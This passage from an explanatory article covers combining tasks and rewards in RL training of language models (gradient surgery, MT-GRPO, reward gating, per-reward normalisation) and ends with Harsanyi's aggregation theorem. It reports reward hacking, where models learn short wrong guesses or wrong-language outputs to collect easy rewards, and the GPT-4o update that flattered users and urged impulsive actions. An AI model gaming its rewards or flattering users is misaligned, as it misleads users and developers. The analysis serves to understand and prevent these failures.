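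A task that the model always solves gives no signal either. This is mostly harmless, but updates for other tasks can make the model worse at it, and GRPO won't correct the decline until some of the model's answers start to fail.

### Gradient surgery and the well-tuned sum

In 2020, Yu and colleagues proposed gradient surgery, also known as PCGrad, which edits conflicting gradients before adding them. They expected the worst trouble when three things coincide: gradients conflict, their lengths differ greatly, and the total return curves sharply in the direction of the update. Surgery targets the conflict by removing from each gradient the part that points against the other:

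$$g_1'=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2\rVert^2}\,g_2=(5,5),\qquad g_2'=g_2-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2}\,g_1=(0,1)$$

For the earlier gradients (10, 0) and (−1, 1), the edited gradients sum to (5, 6). A small step along that sum improves task 1 by 50η and task 2 by η.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves that surgery always amounts to reweighting the tasks at each step. In the example, multiplying the original gradients by 1.1 and 6 gives exactly (5, 6). In the paper's experiments on image tasks and on sets of 10 and 50 robot-control tasks, neither surgery nor any of several similar methods consistently beat an unweighted sum.

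On the 50 robot tasks, surgery had a slightly higher average success rate than the sum, but the difference was not significant. One run of surgery took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the sum. On a dataset with 40 image-labelling tasks, surgery was roughly 35 times slower because it computes a separate gradient for every task. Earlier studies had reported that surgery beat the sum on the ten robot tasks. Kurin and colleagues eliminated that advantage by improving the sum's training with standard techniques, including a better way of normalising rewards. Their "plain" sum therefore already dealt with the problem that PopArt addresses, so their result is not evidence against normalisation. They suggest that the specialised methods help mainly by reducing overfitting, which developers can do with less computation by stopping training earlier.

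Most of these comparisons use averages, which can hide a neglected task. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, plotted the tasks separately. They trained translation models from English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French from 10% to 90% to trace a trade-off curve between the two languages. Surgery and four other methods all fell on the same curve, so a suitable fixed mixture could match any of them. In most runs, the methods' automatic weights barely changed during training.

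When the second language was Romanian, which had a much smaller dataset, there was no trade-off on the test data, and a 30–70 split of the training examples gave the best results in both languages. The specialised methods settled near equal weights and did significantly worse. Xin and colleagues also found that trying only three learning rates could shift the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. A new method can therefore look better just because its inventors tuned the older one less carefully.

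The two studies make a strong case against assuming that conflicting gradients need special treatment, but they don't show that developers will find the right weights. Nine mixtures cover two languages well, but a search over nine tasks would take far more runs. The translation models also learned from correct examples, so they could not have had the plateaus that Schaul and colleagues describe.

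In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) present a gradient method that starts from the weighted sum's gradient and searches nearby for a direction that is better for the objective that would gain least. They limit the correction so that it can't favour any objective beyond the weight its users chose. They prove that the weighted sum's gradient is zero at any point where the method settles. The method may reach that point by a better route, but users still have to choose the weights.

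### Language models across several domains

Recent experiments disagree about how much domains interfere with each other. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, on chat, or on an equal mixture. They also tested surgery, both on the whole network at once and separately on each of its modules, such as a single attention block. The scores are averages over three benchmarks each, and one of the chat benchmarks can go below zero:

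| Training | Maths | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Maths only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Both, plain mixture | 58.9 | 38.0 |
| Both, surgery on whole network | 58.7 | 49.4 |
| Both, surgery on each module | 60.0 | 50.6 |

The plain mixture scores 2.4 points below the maths specialist and 9.9 below the chat specialist. Surgery on each module closes nearly half of the maths gap and more than closes the chat gap, so a network of this size can come close to the maths specialist while beating the chat specialist. Even a mixture with 90% maths prompts scores below the maths specialist.

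Nearly all of the chat loss comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval, where the mixture scores 26.2 and the chat specialist scores 57.2. On the other two benchmarks, the mixture is 2.4 points ahead and 1.0 point behind. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third domain, the plain mixture's chat score rose to 49.3, slightly above the 48.2 for surgery on each module. The overall averages were 44.6 for the mixture and 45.0 for surgery. With a Llama model, surgery still led, 32.6 to 27.3. Cai and colleagues took most training settings from earlier work, so the warning about poorly tuned baselines applies here too.

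Training on one domain after another was riskier. The Qwen model's final maths score was 59.9 when it was trained on chat, then maths, then instruction following, but only 0.9 when maths came first and chat second.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found much less interference. Its researchers first fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 14 million examples. They then used GRPO to train five specialists and one model on the combined data. They also distilled the specialists into a single model, which learned to match the relevant specialist's probabilities on answers it had written itself. Some of the results were:

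| Benchmark | Before RL | Specialist in that domain | Mixed training | Distilled from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (AIME'25) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 | 65.0 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | 52.0 | 58.9 | 56.6 | 58.9 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 | 53.8 | 53.6 | 55.2 |
| Instructions (IFBench) | 38.4 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 59.2 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 |

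Over all nine benchmarks in the paper, mixed training averages 61.2, while the specialists average 60.2 in their own domains. Mixed training scores about two points lower in coding, a difference small enough to be noise. It also used fewer steps per domain, with 1,000 steps shared among five domains, compared with 400 for each specialist.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. *To Mix or To Merge* used only rewards that a program could check, and its model had already practised most of the skills during fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues combined checkable maths rewards with chat scores from a reward model, and found that maths training usually makes a model's word choice less varied, while chat training makes it more varied. The two kinds of training may therefore pull the network in opposite directions.

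*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports mixed results from combining maths, code and logic puzzles in training. Adding either maths or puzzles to code training improved performance on code, but adding any other domain to puzzle training worsened performance on puzzles. A model trained on maths and puzzles together was worse at code than one trained on either alone. Code had no weight in that mixture, so the reward would not have shown the loss.

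### Training more on the weakest task

A developer can also raise a task's weight whenever its score lags. Ramesh and colleagues first tried putting weight on whichever task had the lowest reward. Nearly all the weight went to one task until another became the worst, then jumped to that one. The arithmetic puzzles got almost no training after the early steps.

Their final method, MT-GRPO, also considers how fast each task is improving. It scores task k as

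$$s_k=I_k+\lambda J_k$$

where Jₖ is the task's reward and Iₖ is its latest improvement. Tasks that score below the weighted average gain weight. A large λ concentrates training on the worst task, and a small one favours any task that has stopped improving.

In experiments with three and nine tasks, MT-GRPO raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 percentage points over ordinary GRPO and by about 6 over DAPO. With three tasks, average accuracy rose too. With nine tasks, increasing λ helped the worst task but lowered the average, and small values of λ improved performance on hard tasks but reduced it on easy ones. With a larger model and a mixture of maths, science questions and pattern puzzles, MT-GRPO's worst-task accuracy was 12.6 points higher than DAPO's 25.0%. MT-GRPO reached DAPO's final worst-task accuracy in 5.5 hours, while DAPO took 13.3.

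These are big gains for tasks that the model can learn but had made little progress on. But the formula adds weight to any task with low rewards and little improvement, so a task that the model can't learn would keep gaining weight and take training away from the others. The method also assumes that rewards reflect real success, which is a safer assumption for puzzles than for conversation.

### Is the conflict real?

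Policy B's developers could start by training a specialist on the third task alone, from the same initial model. If it also scores 0.05, the other two tasks aren't causing the low score. The task may be too hard for the model, or its reward may give no signal. If the specialist scores 0.6, mixing the tasks lowers performance on the third. The comparison is fair only if the specialist and the mixed model get similar amounts of training on that task. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) compares specialists in four domains with a model that learns the domains in sequence, keeping all other training settings the same.

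A specialist has the whole network to itself, so its success doesn't show whether mixed training handled the task badly or the network is too small for all three tasks. Training a larger network on the same mixture helps test whether capacity is the problem. When Xin and colleagues made their translation model up to four times as deep, French and Chinese both improved across the whole range of mixtures. Even the deepest model trained slightly faster than the original did with one of the specialised methods. However, a larger network may also be easier to train, so an improvement doesn't prove that the smaller one lacked capacity.

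The most convincing evidence would be a network of the same size that does well on every task. If a different sampling schedule, task order or training method produces scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.6, the original 0.05 was a failure of optimisation. The distilled model in *To Mix or To Merge* is a modest example, since it matches the coding specialist on LiveCodeBench v6 and stays close to or above the other specialists in the table. A higher average, or even a higher score on the worst task, isn't enough, because scores on other tasks may have fallen.

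Failing to find such a network is weaker evidence, because the developers may not have tried the right schedule. But if every change that helps the third task hurts the first two, and several quite different methods end up on the same curve, a real trade-off at that network size is the more likely explanation. The developers then have to use a larger network or decide how much each task matters.

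## Several rewards for the same answer

Larger networks and better sampling schedules can help when each prompt belongs to one task. When several rewards score the same answer, such as one for correctness and one for brevity, there are no separate tasks to rebalance, and GRPO uses only the total reward. Training may then increase the easy rewards without improving the hard one, even if the hard one measures what people use the model for.

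### Easy rewards come first

The maths experiment by Yuan and colleagues gave up to one point each for accuracy, format and length. The format point required a reasoning block followed by an answer block and nothing else. Solutions of up to 2,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) earned the full length point. Longer solutions earned less, down to zero at 3,000 tokens, where generation stopped.

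Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, a gain about four times as large as the loss in accuracy. Solutions became much shorter, and soon most were well formatted but wrong.

Even a limit of 2,800 tokens can cause this, because a model that works through a hard problem may run out of tokens before closing the answer block and lose the format point as well. Suppose an unfinished solution earns nothing, a finished one is right 80% of the time, and a quick guess is right 5% of the time. A guess then earns 2.05 points on average and a finished solution earns 2.8, so working through the problem earns more on average only if the model finishes more than about 73% of its attempts. If accuracy were the only reward, finishing just over 6% would be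 enough.

Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in and argue that it is hard to reverse, because GRPO can learn to prefer correct solutions only from groups that contain at least one. They sampled eight solutions per problem. If every solution had a 25.8% chance of being correct, about 9% of groups would contain no correct solution. If the chance were 9.0%, about 47% of groups would contain none. Both shares are higher in practice because problems vary in difficulty.

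Training Qwen3-4B with equal weights on the rewards made it worse at maths. Its average accuracy over three benchmarks fell from 55.9% to 37.5%, and its accuracy on the hardest, the AIME competition, fell from 26.0% to 6.8%. But a weaker model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, improved from 8.5% to 15.9% with the same rewards and equal weights.

### Weights that adapt during training

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection, recalculates the weights as training goes on. For each reward i, it keeps a running mean μᵢ, a standard deviation σᵢ and the latest change in the mean, Δᵢ. With the settings they used for maths, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the weights are

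$$w_i=\frac{K\,S_iV_iP_i}{\sum_j S_jV_jP_j},\qquad S_i=\log\!\big(1+e^{5(\bar\mu-\mu_i)}\big),\quad V_i=1+\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i},\quad P_i=\log\!\big(1+e^{-5\Delta_i}\big)$$

where K is the number of rewards and μ̄ is the average of their means. S is large for a reward that lags behind the others, V for one that varies a lot relative to its mean, and P for one that has stopped improving or is getting worse.

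The formula can change the weights a lot. Suppose accuracy averages 0.1, format and length average 0.95, all three are yes-or-no rewards, and none has changed recently. Accuracy then gets a weight of about 2.87 out of 3, and the other two get about 0.07 each. A short, well-formatted wrong answer now earns 0.13 points instead of 2, so the policy gains little by guessing.

On Qwen3-4B, the adaptive weights raised average accuracy to 60.7%, compared with 37.5% for equal weights. But format compliance fell from 94.4% to 70.2% and the length score from 94.2 to 69.3, so the mean of the three scores fell from 75.35 to 66.75. If format and length matter equally, the adaptive run is better only when accuracy counts for more than about 51% of the total. That condition is easy to accept for a maths tutor, but harder if another program reads the answers and can't use the 30% in the wrong format.

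The comparison also lacks a run trained on accuracy alone. Such a run might have done as well, since the adaptive method can give format and length almost no weight. Yuan and colleagues report single runs, and the AIME test has only 30 distinct problems. The adaptive method's gain there over the untrained model, from 26.0% to 32.0%, therefore amounts to about two problems.

Their experiments on answering questions with citations give a clearer result, because adaptive weights improved both scores. On ELI5, a set of open-ended questions, equal weights raised Qwen3-4B's citation score from 39.0 to 44.6 but lowered its correctness from 22.2 to 18.0. Adaptive weights raised them to 59.5 and 23.5. In one example of the failure, the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of a government department but never named the person the question asked about, Rob Davies, although his name was in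 the retrieved text.

The adaptive method made little difference when Yuan and colleagues instead used scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together. It raised Qwen3-4B's average only from 78.9 to 79.5.

### A model with a reliable shortcut

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, define this kind of failure exactly. Let J_f be the expected aggregate reward and J* the expected true value. The aggregate exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy π_f that maximises it, some other policy π satisfies

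$$J_f(\pi_f)>J_f(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi_f)<J^*(\pi)$$

This test is stricter than hackability because the two reward functions must conflict on the policy that training aims for. The definition therefore covers only conflicts that successful training would reach.

Li and colleagues study a simple model with a primary reward, such as correctness, and an auxiliary reward, such as brevity. The policy chooses between an action that favours the auxiliary reward, one that favours the primary reward, and one that earns nothing. The compatibility η is the chance that either of the first two actions earns both rewards. When it doesn't earn both, the auxiliary action always earns the auxiliary reward, whereas the primary action earns the primary reward only with probability ρ, the primary success rate. With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the outcomes are:

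| Outcome | Average of the two rewards | True value (0.9 primary, 0.1 auxiliary) | Chance with auxiliary action | Chance with primary action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Auxiliary only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Primary only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

The auxiliary action has an average reward of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55, and the primary action has 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505. Their true values are 0.19 and 0.83, respectively. The aggregate is therefore 0.045 higher for the much worse action, only because the primary action sometimes fails.

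Li and colleagues prove that this happens under any symmetric rule (one that treats the two rewards interchangeably) that scores earning one reward higher than earning none, and earning both at least as high as earning one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's expected updates then drive the probability of the auxiliary action to 1 from any starting point. The margin between the two actions is (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the increase in score from earning one reward instead of none.

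One simulation started with a 45% chance of the primary action and a 5% chance of the auxiliary one. The primary action became more likely at first, but the auxiliary action then displaced it, reaching 99% after about 10,000 updates. The true value rose and fell with the probability of the primary action, the pattern Goodhart's law predicts.

The theorem concerns average updates on a single prompt in a model with fixed actions. It shows which of those actions wins, but not whether a real network will find a better kind of answer. For example, if a network learned to give solutions that were always short and right 60% of the time, they would earn an average of 0.8, and training with the same symmetric rule would favor them over both actions in the table.

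### Why a small weight may not help

A natural remedy is to give the auxiliary reward a small weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the aggregate in the model would equal the true value and rank the primary action higher, at 0.83 to 0.19.

But GRPO can cancel the effect of a reward's weight on hard prompts. Suppose none of four answers is correct and one is short. If brevity has a weight of 0.1, the rewards are (0.1, 0, 0, 0). Their mean is 0.025 and their standard deviation is about 0.043, so the advantages are +1.73 for the short answer and −0.58 for the others. If brevity has a weight of 0.5, the rewards, their mean and their standard deviation are all five times as large, so the advantages don't change.

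The weight does matter once the group contains a correct answer. With one long correct answer and one short wrong one, the rewards are (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0), and the short answer gets an advantage of −0.40. Whether a small weight works therefore depends on how many groups contain no correct answer, since any short answers in those groups are reinforced at full strength. On a hard task, most groups can lack a correct answer.

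Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary reward's weight would need to be in their model when no answer can earn both rewards. If the primary action succeeds 90% of the time, any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe. If it succeeds 30% of the time and the policy starts out mostly choosing it, the auxiliary weight must be below about a fifth of the primary weight. If the policy instead starts out mostly choosing the auxiliary action, even a thousandth of the primary weight is too much.

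*GDPO* reports a similar difficulty with a 7-billion-parameter model that earned one reward for correct maths and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit, but reducing it to 0.25 clearly did.

Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, would preserve the weights. In Li and colleagues' model, the primary action then wins whenever the ratio of the auxiliary weight to the primary weight is below the primary success rate. Their experiments with language models used this variant only with equal weights, so they don't show whether it would work with a small auxiliary weight. But in *GDPO*'s experiments on teaching a model to call software tools, none of the model's outputs were correctly formatted when the division was skipped, compared with 76% under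 ordinary GRPO.

### Auxiliary credit only for correct answers

Another option is to give the auxiliary reward only to answers that earn the primary one. Li and colleagues call their version trust-anchored gating. In most of their experiments, a correct and short answer earns 1, a correct but long one earns 0.5, and any wrong answer earns 0. In the example from their model, gating lowers the value of the auxiliary action to 0.10 and leaves the primary action at 0.505. They prove that GRPO's expected updates then converge to the primary action from any starting point if η is below 1 and the primary success rate is above zero.

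The gate also removes the problem on hard prompts. If no answer in a group is correct, every reward is zero, so the policy learns nothing, which is better than learning to guess quickly.

Li and colleagues automate the choice of primary reward by training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and choosing the reward that changes the model's behaviour least. They reason that a shortcut usually requires answers that the original model would almost never give. The rule chose correctness in every setting they tested, where the auxiliary rewards changed the model 2.8 to 23 times as much. But a reward that the model already earns almost every time, such as one for polite wording, would also hardly change the model, so the rule could choose it instead. Developers who know what their model is for can name the primary reward themselves.

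The gate needs a reliable test of the primary reward, because a policy that exploits a loophole in that test now earns the auxiliary credit too. The gate also removes any incentive to be brief when wrong, although many users would rather read a short wrong answer than a long one.

Gating can loosen the auxiliary requirement more than developers want. *GDPO* used a similar gate on its length reward, again with a 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME problems, the gate raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. On the easier MATH benchmark, it raised that share from 0.1% to 1.4% without changing accuracy, which stayed at 93.9%. One advantage of the gate was that lowering the length reward's weight now loosened the limit steadily, as developers would expect.

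### Results on maths and programming

Li and colleagues compared gating with other rules on hard maths problems. They capped answers at 512 tokens for the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of four answers was right. The auxiliary reward went to answers under 200 tokens in one setting and to any negative final answer in the other, although only about 5% of the true answers were negative.

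When trained on correctness alone, the smaller model solved 48.1% of problems and the larger one solved 63.4%. Adding the brevity reward with equal weight reduced these rates to 13.8% and 22.0% and shortened the average answer to nine tokens, just enough to state a guess. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the two models solved 20.2% and 21.3%. With gating, they solved 45.3% and 58.1%, and their answers were 33% and 44% shorter than with correctness alone.

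One of the failed rules rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, yet it also led to nine-token guesses. The rule gave no reward for a long correct solution, so a model that couldn't yet solve problems briefly got more reward by guessing and occasionally being right. The partial credit for long correct answers is therefore an important part of gating.

With the reward for negative answers, equal weights made nearly every answer negative, and the models solved only 2.6% and 4.1% of problems. With gating, they solved 49.4% and 63.2%. Three of the other rules worked on one model but not the other. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 worked only on the larger model, which solved 61.6%. Ignoring the auxiliary reward in a random half of the groups also worked only on the larger model. Giving credit only to answers that earned both rewards worked on the smaller model, which solved 38.7%, but not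 on the larger, which solved 5.1%.

Failures can also come late in training. With a 30-billion-parameter model and the negative-answer reward, equal weights gave about the same accuracy as training on correctness alone for most of the run, but accuracy then fell to 4.4%. A developer who stopped training before the drop would have concluded that the weights were safe. With the brevity reward, the same model's answers repeatedly collapsed and recovered, and its accuracy ended at 57.9%, compared with 66.3% for gating and 70.8% for correctness alone.

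On two Llama models, gating had a smaller advantage in the brevity setting. Its accuracy was 65.7% and 62.7%, compared with 76.6% for the correctness reward alone. Several ungated rules reached 55% to 62% because the models learned to reason within the length limit.

In programming, the primary reward required passing every test, and the auxiliary reward required running in under 60 milliseconds. Equal weights reduced the share of problems that the larger Qwen model solved from 59.3% to 35.0%; with gating, the share was 59.5%. But 20.1% of the programs from the equal-weight run were both correct and faster than a human reference solution, compared with 16.4% from the run trained on correctness alone and 21.5% from the gated run. Someone with no use for slow programs could reasonably prefer the equal-weight model to the one trained on correctness alone.

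### Are the weights simply wrong?

Li and colleagues agree with Yuan and colleagues that individually meaningful rewards can combine badly. One can reply that equal weights give a short wrong answer the same total reward as a long correct one. If developers don't consider those answers equally good, they specified their objective incorrectly, and training optimized it as specified.

The two-action model supports this reply. Its primary action is truly better only if ρ times the primary reward's true weight exceeds the auxiliary reward's true weight. If the true weights are equal, the auxiliary action is better because it earns a reward more reliably. So the theorem shows what happens when people use a symmetric rule for an asymmetric goal.

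The reply also fits some of the experiments. In the brevity setting, Qwen3-4B's equal-weight run ended with 20.7% of its answers correct and 100% short, for an average of 0.60. Gating produced 43.8% correct and 70.5% short answers, for an average of 0.57. The equal-weight run's nine-token guesses were slightly better by the equal-weight standard.

It doesn't fit the run with weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for shortness. That run ended with 20.0% of answers correct and all of them short, for a weighted score of 0.28. The model trained on correctness alone gave 50.3% correct and 19.9% short answers, which scores 0.47 under the same weights. Even if those weights had matched exactly what the developers wanted, training would still have missed a much better policy.

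In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, training with equal weights did worse than some alternatives even when the three scores are weighted equally. A fixed set of weights that gave accuracy half the total produced 45.9% accuracy, 97.2% format compliance and a length score of 97.1. Equal weights produced 37.5%, 94.4% and 94.2. Two older adaptive rules also beat equal weights on all three. These are single runs, and the equal-weight one may have been unlucky, but different priorities can't explain why it scored lower on every component.

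Another run by Li and colleagues shows that rewarding brevity early in training can do lasting harm. They used a constrained method that rewards brevity only until half the answers are short. Once the share passed half, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. The smaller Qwen model still ended with all of its answers short and 12.7% of them correct, compared with 31.0% correct when correctness was the only reward from the start. By the time the brevity reward was gone, the model had stopped producing the longer solutions it needed to learn from.

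So meaningful rewards can be enough to cause a failure, and wrong weights only partly explain it. The evidence comes from the rewards for brevity, format and speed. The reward for negative answers is a deliberate loophole, so its results are little evidence of what happens when every reward is sound.

### Normalising each reward separately

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trace part of the problem to differences in how much the rewards vary. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with GRPO's advantage are about 0.20 and 0.98, so training mostly follows the second. MO-GRPO instead standardises each reward within the group before adding them:

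$$A_j=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{r_{ij}-\mathrm{mean}_i}{\mathrm{std}_i}$$

Here r_ij is answer j's score on reward i, and mean_i and std_i are that reward's mean and standard deviation in the group. Both correlations become about 0.71, and changing a reward's units no longer has any effect.

Ichihara and colleagues tested MO-GRPO on translation, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, a Llama model trained to translate English into Japanese learned to write simple English instead, which scored very high on the Japanese readability measure. A separate language model chose its output over the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for MO-GRPO. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of GRPO's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO and 14.7% for the untrained model.

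The readability scores were flawed because they rewarded text in the wrong language. Fixing this achieved most of what normalisation did. When the researchers penalised non-Chinese outputs in the Chinese task, GRPO's share of them fell to 1.2% and its preference rate rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%.

In a third experiment, one reward tended to favour long answers and the other favoured answers of a set length. Training with MO-GRPO barely changed either score. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the best outcome when two important rewards conflict, but it means the model learned very little.

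*GDPO* uses the same sum, optionally with weights, and then rescales the advantages across the whole batch. With equal weights, the rescaling doesn't change how the answers in a group rank. On maths with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *GDPO* reached 29.4% accuracy on AIME, compared with 23.1% for GRPO, and exceeded the length limit less often. Both methods earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps and lost accuracy as they did. GDPO then recovered better, but only to about the untrained model's 29.8%.

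Normalising each reward separately distinguishes some answers that GRPO treats alike, though fewer than *GDPO* suggests. In one of the paper's examples, three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each answer's total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. According to the paper, GDPO's should be non-zero, but the two standardised lists are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel and GDPO's advantages are zero too.

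What the method does change is the value of being rare. Suppose that only the first of four answers is correct and that only the second and third have the right format:

| Answer | Correct | Format | GRPO advantage | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

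The correct answer is now reinforced most because correctness is rarer than good formatting. If the two columns were swapped, the single well-formatted answer would be instead. So the method helps the primary reward when correct answers are scarce and the auxiliary behaviour is common, but it also helps a shortcut while the shortcut is still rare.

This may explain why the experiments disagree. When Yuan and colleagues used GDPO with equal weights, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 52.5%, compared with 37.5% with GRPO. Li and colleagues found that MO-GRPO collapsed in every setting they tried on Qwen, including brevity, where the smaller model solved only 15.1% of problems. Before training, that model gave a short answer 2.4% of the time and a correct one 6.8% of the time, so separate normalisation initially pushed it harder towards brevity than towards correctness. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge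 that equal weights after normalisation can be a problem when one reward matters more than another, for example if safety matters more than style.

*Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with another difference in scale. It trains image generators, and the highest reward a picture can earn varies from prompt to prompt. The method moves each picture's scores towards the best combinations found for the same prompt, and drops reward models that show signs of being exploited. People preferred its pictures nearly 80% of the time. Li and colleagues adapted only the scoring rule to maths, where it collapsed like the others.

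Ba and colleagues also propose a useful check for neglected rewards, which is to count how often an output beats the baseline on every reward at once. With their method, 48.0% of pictures did so when there were two rewards and 17.1% when there were four.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company's first explanation, attributed the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

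OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, explains that the company trains its chat models on many reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy.

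Adding a reward can weaken the primary reward's influence even if no one changes the primary reward. Under Ichihara and colleagues' formula, adding a second, uncorrelated reward with the same standard deviation lowers the primary reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage from 1 to about 0.71. This figure is only an illustration, because OpenAI's account doesn't include the reward weights or the name of the training algorithm.

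The case is weaker evidence that sound rewards can combine badly. OpenAI says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal was itself flawed. The company also changed several things at once and described its findings as an early assessment, so outsiders cannot tell how much combining the rewards contributed.

It does show how a failure of this kind can pass review. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried the model also seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this trial was likely to favour the same agreeable answers that the new reward had encouraged. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company has since called this the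 wrong decision and promised to test for sycophancy before future releases.

*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. It proposes using them only to assess models. OpenAI keeps them as a reward because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which is useful to know in training. Gating would be a compromise, in which a thumbs-up counts toward the reward only when a separate check finds the answer sound. Such a check is easy to arrange for a maths problem but much harder for the personal advice that many people now want from ChatGPT.

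## People who want different things from one model

Besides favouring flattery, a reward based on thumbs-up ratings pools many people's ratings into one number, as if they all wanted the same thing. When they want different things, the weights in the aggregate determine whose interests give way. Economists have long studied this problem, and one of their best-known results supports using a weighted sum.

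### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem about a planner who chooses on behalf of several people. It has three conditions. First, each person's preferences over risky prospects satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which means that the person has a utility function and prefers whichever prospect has the higher average utility. Second, the planner's preferences satisfy the same axioms. Third, whenever everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner. As Mongin (1994) states the result, the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

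$$u=\sum_i a_i u_i+b$$

The weights are all positive if the planner also prefers any prospect that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

A choice like the mine owner's, between guaranteed utilities of (5, 5) and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10), shows why. Each person expects 5 either way and is indifferent, so the planner must be indifferent too. The planner therefore can't multiply the two utilities, because that would favour the guaranteed outcome.

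Under the earlier lemma about weighted sums, a committee could use different weights for each decision, but Harsanyi's planner has to use the same weights every time. This stronger conclusion depends on the assumption that the planner maximises expected utility. Anyone who thinks the planner should prefer the certain (5, 5) has a reason to reject that assumption.

The theorem also doesn't determine what the weights should be. Critch and Russell describe a robot that Alice and Bob own together. It must either cut a cake in half for them or give one of them the whole cake. Each assigns a utility of 0 to no cake, 20 to half and 30 to the whole. With equal weights, cutting the cake scores 40 and giving it all to one person scores 30, so the robot cuts it.

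But Alice would make the same choices if her utilities were 0, 200 and 300. With equal weights, the robot would then give her the whole cake, for a score of 300 instead of 220. Equal weights are therefore meaningful only if a unit of Alice's utility matters as much as a unit of Bob's. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses a related doubt, which the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that a theorem about adding up utilities may not support utilitarianism unless those utilities measure well-being. Utilitarianism is the view that the best action is the one that produces the most total well-being.

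The theorem also requires people to agree about the probabilities. Pivato points out that Harsanyi's framework assumes known, objective probabilities, and that Mongin proved in 1995 that the theorem fails when people have different beliefs. In that case, a planner who maximises expected utility can't respect every preference that people share.

### When beliefs differ

Neither Alice nor Bob cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They have to instruct the robot before anyone sees the cake. One policy gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from an even split, so both prefer it.

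A robot that sees the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't carry out this policy, because by then the colour no longer affects what the cake is worth to anyone. The robot gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below one third, cuts the cake if her weight is between one third and two thirds, and gives Alice everything if it is higher. Two options tie at each boundary, but even using the colour to break ties would not give both owners an expected 27.

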